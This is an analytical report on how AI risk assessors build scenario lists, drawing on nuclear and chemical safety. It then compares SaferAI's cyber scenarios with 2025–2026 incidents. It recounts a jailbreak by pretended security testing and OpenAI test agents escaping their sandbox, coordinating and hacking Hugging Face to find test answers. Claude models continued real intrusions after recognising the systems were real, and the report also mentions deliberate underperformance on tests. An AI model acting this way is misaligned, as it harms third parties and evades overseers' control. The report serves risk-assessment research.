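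Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy has a better chance of covering the possibilities, because it starts from what an AI system can do and doesn't require an attacker. They also distinguish risks that a method misses because of its blind spots from risks that nobody could foresee. For the unforeseeable ones, they recommend leaving an ample buffer in the assessed risk, which is sensible protection but doesn't help a developer decide what to test for.

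### Whether pruning removes nothing important

SaferAI's pruning rules favour attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. The rejected scenarios can still add up, even if each one is minor. Suppose an analyst keeps nine of 560 combinations, and each of the other 551 carries 1 per cent of the risk of a kept one (an invented figure). Together, the rejected scenarios carry 5.51 times the risk of one kept scenario, or 38 per cent of the total.

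SaferAI responds that the scenarios it keeps represent the others. An analyst would work out how each modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents before comparing the results with a risk threshold. A model of ransomware against one kind of small firm could reasonably represent attacks on other small firms. But this approach doesn't cover a rejected attack that resembles none of the nine modelled scenarios.

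Chemical safety analysts have used a different pruning rule. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Most teams first dropped the scenarios with the mildest consequences, however likely they were, and then those that were both fairly mild and very unlikely. They kept very unlikely scenarios if the consequences were among the worst.

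The chemical analysts' rule suits the search for new hazards better than SaferAI's. SaferAI removes unrealistic combinations, and Murray and colleagues give the example of hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. The chemical analysts' rule would keep such an attack on the list if the result could be bad enough. However, the list would be longer and include more scenarios that are hard to estimate.

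### Whether the steps include every route

When an attacker has several ways to complete a step, a model can include a leak term for the ways that nobody listed. Suppose a group can gain administrator rights by two routes, with chances of success of 0.2 and 0.1. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28.

Now add a leak term of 0.1 for all other routes:

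P = 1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.352.

The estimate rises by about a quarter. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, but they acknowledge that it is important and do not claim to have included every path to success.

This omission matters less within SaferAI's stages than it might seem. Its ransomware model estimates most stages as a whole, so experts can already allow for unlisted techniques. It matters more for the chain of nine stages, because an attack may succeed without a stage that the model treats as necessary, as when criminals extort a firm with stolen data alone. The listed chain succeeds 6.4 per cent of the time. With a leak of 2 per cent (an invented figure), the success rate becomes

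P = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.064) ≈ 0.083.

If the damage per success stays the same, the annual loss rises from $102 million to about $132 million. A small leak makes a large difference here because the listed chain rarely succeeds.

An analyst can estimate a leak term from records of how often attackers succeed by any route. If attackers gained administrator rights in 35 per cent of recorded attempts and the two listed routes explain only 28 per cent, a leak of about 0.1 would fill the gap. This could work for the baseline, but an AI system that doesn't exist yet has no such records.

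Kaplan and Garrick proposed something similar for the whole list of scenarios in their definition of risk. They answered the objection that no list is ever complete by adding one more entry:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N + 1,

where scenario N + 1 stands for everything not otherwise listed. The list is then complete by definition, but somebody still has to give the extra entry a probability and a consequence.

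One way to estimate the chance of an unlisted event is from how long people have gone without one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n years without such an event, the chance of one next year is 1/(n + 2). That is about 2 per cent after fifty years without an event and 20 per cent after three. For AI the record is short, and it comes mostly from weaker models than the one a developer is about to release. The extra entry and the leak term keep readers from mistaking the sum over the list for the whole risk, but they do not help anyone discover which hazard is missing.

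Splitting a scenario into steps helps analysts find new factors, because it reveals bottlenecks and shows how abilities combine. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success (invented figures), so it succeeds 25 per cent of the time. An AI ability that raises either step to 90 per cent brings the total to 45 per cent, and a model with both abilities brings it to 81 per cent. That is a rise of 56 percentage points, while adding the two separate effects would give only 40. Murray and colleagues make the general point that a capability may be below the level of concern alone but not in combination with another.

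The researchers expect larger networks to reveal connections that specialists miss. Their example is a test that fails to bring out an AI model's full ability, perhaps because the model deliberately performs badly. One such failure would lower the estimates in every risk model that uses the test. This factor is important, but the researchers thought of it themselves, and their present network does not include it. They have not yet shown that a network would find others like it.

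### What happened in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers who tried to identify every way a reactor could fail understood their system much better than AI developers understand theirs. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used event trees and fault trees to trace possible accidents at two reactors. It estimated the chance of a core melt at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

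Breaking accidents into steps changed what engineers worried about. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk. This was a success for decomposition, although it mostly re-ranked known failures and added few new ones.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis assessed the study for the Commission. The group valued the method but was "certain that the error bands are understated" and could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues quote the review's reasons as inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty, which all concern estimation. The group also thought that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts can at most give good reasons to think that what they left out is small.

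The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, followed in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Slovic and colleagues attribute the operators' repeated misdiagnoses to inadequate training and a badly designed control room.

The 1975 study had stressed small leaks among other dangers, so the accident at Three Mile Island doesn't show that it had missed the hazard. Analysts knew the harm and much of the pathway. But the study had treated operators mainly as people who might fail to act, and analysts had underrated the risk that operators would make an accident worse by acting, as they did at Three Mile Island.

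A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had revealed another gap. The cables that controlled the reactor's safety systems ran too close together, so a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Suppose each system fails once in 100 demands (the figures are invented). If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 10 billion demands. But if each demand also carries a one in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables them all, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands. An analyst who hadn't thought of the fire could keep improving the five separate estimates and never get close to that rate.

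Nuclear analysts kept the method and extended it, notably in how it treats human error. They could learn from accidents partly because reactor designs change slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can itself generate failure paths that the usual diagrams do not show. A list of hazards that is complete when written might therefore soon be out of date.

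### Whether experts notice what is missing

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people judge an incomplete diagram of why a car fails to start. The full diagram had six branches of causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full diagram and others saw a version with three branches missing.

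Every participant estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start were due to each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities", so people who saw a shortened diagram should have counted delays from the missing causes under "all other problems".

Students who saw the full diagram gave 7.8 per cent to "all other problems", 19.5 to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition and 5.1 to mischief. Without the last three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent, the sum of all four figures, but it rose only to 14.0. The table includes the other groups, from the later account by Slovic and colleagues.

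| Participants | Missing branches | Number | Share given to "all other" | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing points (15.5 of 38.1) into "all other problems", while students with the same diagram moved 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, finding that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still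 did not adjust fully. Expertise helps, but a panel of experts can still overlook a large omission.

In a second study by the same team, people who saw a shortened diagram gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start from any cause than people who saw the full one. This result is more worrying for risk estimation because, if AI experts react the same way, leaving a pathway off the diagram could lower even a direct estimate of the total.

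The experiment measured consistency between groups, so the people who saw the full diagram may also have been wrong. Seeing mischief listed as a branch may have led them to exaggerate it. Participants also had to divide up percentages and were not asked to name missing causes. Some might have thought of the ignition system at once if asked.

Even so, the result weakens the case for Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry. "All other problems" is the same kind of entry, and people greatly underestimated it even after being warned that the list was incomplete.

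Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which causes belong in which branch (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included what matters (credibility). Each would call for a different remedy in an AI panel. Organisers could, respectively, have experts write their own list before seeing the official one, define the branches more clearly, or tell experts that the list is only a rough draft.

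SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice false numbers, and he did. A missing route to harm is harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to object to. SaferAI's estimators also had no "all other" entry to fill in.

Experience can limit what people imagine, too. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study by Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the floods they had seen as the worst that could happen. But merely discussing an unlikely danger can make it seem more likely, as leaders in recombinant DNA research found after they raised the remote risk of contamination by new organisms. Organisers who ask a panel to imagine new hazards should therefore use the answers to extend the list of hazards and elicit probabilities in a separate exercise, preferably from other people.

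### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

Several teams working separately might notice more hazards than a single panel would. In the European ASSURANCE project (1998–2001), seven teams analysed an ammonia plant using the same documents, one site visit and a shared set of answers to their questions.

They chose their own techniques for finding hazards, and *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) sorts these into three groups. With top-down techniques, analysts start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. With bottom-up techniques, such as HAZOP, they consider whether a failed device or an abnormal pressure or flow could lead to an accident. With the remaining techniques, they divide the plant into areas and go through checklists based on past accidents and studies.

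Lauridsen and colleagues report that every team identified the most important hazardous events, though the teams used quite different techniques and their scenarios differed substantially in detail. The choice of technique therefore probably mattered less than using one and knowing the plant, which is encouraging for systematic hazard identification.

The test was fairly easy, however, because everyone knew that the danger was escaping ammonia and the tanks, pipes and loading arms were there to inspect. The project also left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, which had been so important at Three Mile Island. And no one had a complete list of the hazards to check the results against, so the comparison would not have revealed a hazard that all seven teams missed.

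The teams' agreement didn't extend to causes. Their models included sets of underlying events that only partly overlapped, so the organisers could not run any two models on the same inputs.

The teams' estimates also differed. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, the highest frequency was 20,000 times the lowest, probably in large part because one team assumed the pipe was in use 20 hours a year and others assumed it was always in use. The six teams that calculated frequencies largely agreed on which events were most and least likely. The seventh team instead counted the safety barriers that would have to fail. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely events, while the other six ranked it as the least likely. A team's method can therefore determine which scenarios remain after pruning, even when all the teams start with the same main hazards.

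An earlier European exercise, from 1988 to 1990, also found very large differences between 11 teams' final results, but its organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail.

The overlap between teams' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose one team finds 20 causes of a leak and another finds 15, with 12 in common (invented figures). The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If its 15 causes are also 60 per cent of all causes, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. Together the teams found 23, so about two are missing. The estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same causes, as people who have read the same papers on AI risk probably do, but it would still be better than nothing. SaferAI could try this by giving the same AI model to two teams and comparing their scenarios before anyone estimates a probability.

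### Whether findings return to the list

Finding a new hazard helps little unless someone adds it to the list of hazards. None of the 12 developers SaferAI graded had committed to revising its risk models after red teaming.

In SaferAI's quantitative method, a new benchmark score needs only a recalculation, but a new attack cannot be added to the network until someone builds a scenario, estimates its baseline and finds experts to judge the uplift. The methodology paper mentions red-team results only as possible evidence about parameters already in the model. Wisakanto and colleagues' method accommodates discoveries more directly, because assessors combine scenarios that arise during the assessment with results from benchmarks and red teaming.

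Murray and colleagues have another way to revisit the list, because a failed prediction would lead them to review the choice of variables as well as the estimates. This check could reveal an omission when losses are higher than predicted. For example, if many criminals got in through payroll companies, total ransom payments might exceed the forecast and lead someone to ask why. The check is unlikely to reveal a new category of harm, because nobody would be measuring that harm.

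### Which methods suit which discovery

The table gives a judgement of what each method could find if people used it well. "Yes" means the method gives them a good reason to look in the right place.

| Method | New category | New pathway | New factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of actors, targets and attacks | No | Yes, if someone studies the empty cells | Rarely |
| Splitting a scenario into steps | No | Sometimes | Yes |
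| Taxonomy of an AI system's features | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Map of who controls what (STPA) | Only with a broad list of losses | Yes | Yes |
| Panel that estimates parameters | No | Only by accident | Sometimes, in discussion |
| Panel with an open first round | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-ended red teaming | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

SaferAI's framework sensibly uses open-ended red teaming, rather than estimation panels, to search for unlisted dangers. But red teamers examine a model, so they are best placed to find out what the model can do. They are less likely to find a factor like the building boom behind the levees, which depends on how people respond over several years. Asking a varied panel an open question is a better way to look for that kind of factor, and neither of SaferAI's estimation panels was asked one.

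Most of the evidence on remedies comes from outside AI. In experiments, warning people that a list was incomplete was not enough, and using specialists helped somewhat. The ammonia project used several teams and got good results for the main hazards. For AI, SaferAI has not tried a leak term above zero, and Wisakanto and colleagues have not yet reported whether their taxonomy leads assessors to hazards they would otherwise miss.

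A direct test would be cheap. SaferAI could take a real attack, remove the route the criminals used from its risk model, and show the model to two panels that have not heard of the case. One panel would only estimate the parameters, while the other would first spend ten minutes listing what the model leaves out. If the second panel identified the missing route much more often, organisers would have good reason to add this step to every exercise. The test could not measure how well a panel finds new categories, because the organisers can only remove something they already know about.

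## The published scenarios compared with the incidents of 2025 and 2026

SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios can be compared with three real AI-driven break-ins, each described in detail by the company that built the AI. In one, a state-sponsored group used AI to spy. In the other two, AI agents broke into outside companies during tests, though nobody had chosen those companies as targets.

### The espionage campaign

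In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its AI model, Claude, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions. The operators bypassed Claude's safety training by pretending to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests.

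SaferAI's ninth scenario, in which a leading state steals data from a defence contractor, is the closest match. A well-resourced state group roughly fits that attacker, and government agencies are in the same target category as the contractor. But SaferAI puts technology and financial companies in a second category and chemical manufacturers in a third, and none of its scenarios pairs top-level state attackers with either. The ninth scenario also involves malware that keeps rewriting itself, whereas this group relied mostly on freely available security tools.

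SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, after the campaign but before Anthropic disclosed it. For the espionage scenario, Murray and colleagues report that all four factors in the risk equation fell when attackers had the AI available that month. Anthropic's account partly supports the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder attackers this skilled. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

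However, a fall in the number of attempts seems unlikely given Anthropic's figures on working time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. If each four-hour task needs ten minutes of human attention, one person could in principle supervise 24 at once. Checking false findings would reduce that number, but one person could probably still supervise more than one task.

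The campaign still doesn't disprove SaferAI's estimate of the total loss, because nobody knows how many of the intrusions the group would have managed without Claude, or how much the intrusions cost the victims.

Anthropic thinks that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to run similar campaigns. If so, some of the risk comes from combinations that are in SaferAI's grid but not in its nine scenarios, such as professional criminals spying on government agencies.

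### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. The agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

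The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most already had the correct answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected OpenAI's grader to check how they had found it, which it didn't. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Tasks with no known solution therefore seem to be a risk factor, and an analyst combining lists of criminals, victims and attack types would be unlikely to think of it.

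Hugging Face fits one of SaferAI's target groups, the data-rich sectors, because that group includes information technology. The break-in through software flaws also resembles the opening stages of the ransomware scenarios. However, all nine scenarios begin with a person or group that wants to cause harm, and this incident had no such actor.

SaferAI left the attacker's intent out of its grid, and that intent would also have been hard to infer from the attack. An investigator who saw only the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have suspected theft or extortion, but neither was the aim. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that discussion had centred on AI helping people attack faster and at greater scale. In this case, he said, the model treated the internet as one more obstacle to its goal.

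### The breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment had left the connection open.

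The three incidents went differently:

- The fictional company in one test shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company that Claude had not been trying to attack.
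- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

None of SaferAI's nine scenarios includes an AI agent that attacks by mistake, and none lists booby-trapped public software as its type of attack. In the second incident, the attacker reached its victim through something the victim trusted, much as the criminals could in the dental supplier example, through the payroll company.

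Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its account supports it well for the third incident. The conclusion is less convincing for the first, in which the model continued after recognising that the system was real.

### Which lists covered which case

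The table compares the three cases with SaferAI's nine scenarios and with the other proposals.

| Case | Actor in the nine? | Target in the nine? | Attack in the nine? | Covered elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Yes | Partly | Partly: data theft, but with different tools | Yes, as a cyberattack in the EU Code |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes, by sector | Partly: the break-in, but not the aim | Yes, as loss of control in the EU Code |
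| Anthropic's tests | No | At least one, by sector | Partly: one attack used booby-trapped software | Loosely, as loss of control; better as an accident in Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy |

The EU Code's loss-of-control category fits the Hugging Face case reasonably well, although OpenAI was able to stop the test runs once it noticed what was happening. But a category is much less specific than a scenario. The Code requires companies to consider loss of control but leaves them to work out that a test of hacking ability might itself cause a break-in.

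Mylius's analysis of an AI company came closer to what went wrong inside OpenAI. In his scenario, the safeguards team shuts an agent down too late. At OpenAI, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. Mylius counted only losses to the AI company in his demonstration, so it would not have drawn attention to the harm to Hugging Face.

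Before SaferAI published its list, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had rehearsed the general danger in exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI developer. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do.

Like SaferAI, the Frontier Model Forum concentrates on human attackers, describing threat modelling as anticipating how "various threat actors" might use AI. Work on cyber risk has often kept that focus even after the Hugging Face case. GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, for example, lists a July 2026 model of how AI could help threat actors build computer worms, one of the novel attacks that experts had mentioned to SaferAI.

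### A doubtful estimate and a missing actor

SaferAI had listed espionage as a scenario, so any error would be in its estimates. It can correct such an error with its existing tools, by asking human experts about the scenario or giving them Anthropic's account as evidence.

New estimates would not have helped with the Hugging Face case, because SaferAI had no model that covered it. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues does name an AI agent as a possible new actor, but they expected novel scenarios to matter little over the next 12 months. The intrusion happened about seven months later. The omission therefore owes more to how SaferAI selected its scenarios than to a failure of imagination, although the paper does not mention an agent that attacks during its own safety test.

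Adding AI agents as a sixth kind of actor would have expanded the original grid from 560 combinations to 6 × 16 × 7 = 672. The selection rules might well have removed all 112 new combinations, because attacks by AI agents had no history. Such attacks also don't suit SaferAI's measure of uplift. Murray and colleagues intend their methodology to cover loss-of-control scenarios, but acknowledge that these have no baseline.

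An analyst could instead make a first estimate of the absolute rate from Anthropic's review, which found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that carried out a million similar runs a year could expect about 43 break-ins. But four of the six runs came from the same faulty test, and counting those four as one incident halves the rate to about one in 47,000.

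Both figures assume that the runs are independent, so neither would have predicted what happened at OpenAI, where agents shared discoveries and persuaded one another to continue. METR investigated the case and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). An analyst using SaferAI's equation would have to decide whether to count them as one attacker or 700.

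### What the authors have said since

SaferAI does not seem to have published a revised list of scenarios or its own comparison of the scenarios with these incidents. Its researchers have said that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach, and that they are working on adding other evidence, including more realistic hacking tests and incident trackers. Incident records could improve the estimates, and SaferAI might also use them to add scenarios if someone is assigned to look for cases that match none of the nine.

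*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the incident as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions. It distinguishes this from the espionage campaign, in which people directed the AI. This supports treating AI agents as a separate kind of actor. One co-author of the cyber report was affiliated with IAPS, but the analysis is not a response on behalf of the report's team.

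### Limits of the comparison

SaferAI's cyber report is about deliberate misuse, so it is unfair to criticize it for omitting accidents. The criticism applies better to the methodology paper, whose stated aim is to map every possible risk scenario, and to any developer who treated the nine scenarios as a complete list of cyber risks.

SaferAI also measured risk in dollars. 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, writes in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the incidents have not caused significant damage. If so, SaferAI could still be right that novel attacks account for a small part of the year's losses. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face case a "warning shot", but a measure of yearly losses gives little weight to warnings.

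SaferAI gave no probability for such an intrusion, so there is no estimate to score against the event. If it had put the chance at 5 per cent a year, the event would count against that figure without refuting it, because events that unlikely do happen.

Three cases are also very few. Suppose a list covers 80 per cent of all incidents. If someone drew three incidents at random, the chance that the list would miss at least two is

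3 × 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10.

A good list would therefore do this badly about one time in ten. These cases are also not a random sample. They stand out because they were unusual, and Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. More routine misuse gets less attention. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a catalogue entry for Anthropic's espionage report, links to a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse of its AI, tagged with 37 labels of the kind Anthropic gives to threat groups. Many of the cases in that report might match SaferAI's scenarios well.

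### What a fair test would need

For a fair test, SaferAI and other teams would register their scenario lists before the test period began, with a probability for each scenario and one for everything not listed. They would also need to agree on what counts as a match. Otherwise a team could write "someone uses AI to harm a company" and claim to have covered almost everything. People who didn't know which team had written which list would compare the lists with every incident in an independent database.

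The test should report coverage by damage as well as by number. If dᵢ is the damage from incident i, coverage by damage is

C = (sum of dᵢ over listed incidents) / (sum of dᵢ over all incidents).

If nine listed incidents cost $1 million each and one unlisted incident cost $41 million (invented figures), the list would cover 90 per cent of the incidents but only 18 per cent of the damage.

The register would need careful upkeep. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in an existing register, with an AI-generated summary from the day OpenAI disclosed its role. It names only GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI later attributed most of the activity to the unreleased research model. It classifies the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure, whereas Hugging Face would fall under data-rich companies in SaferAI's groups. Judges who used the first version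 of each entry could mark a correct scenario as a miss.

Even a careful register would miss break-ins that nobody noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected Claude's activity, and the earliest incident dated from April. Developers would therefore have to search their own test records regularly and report the results, even when they found nothing.
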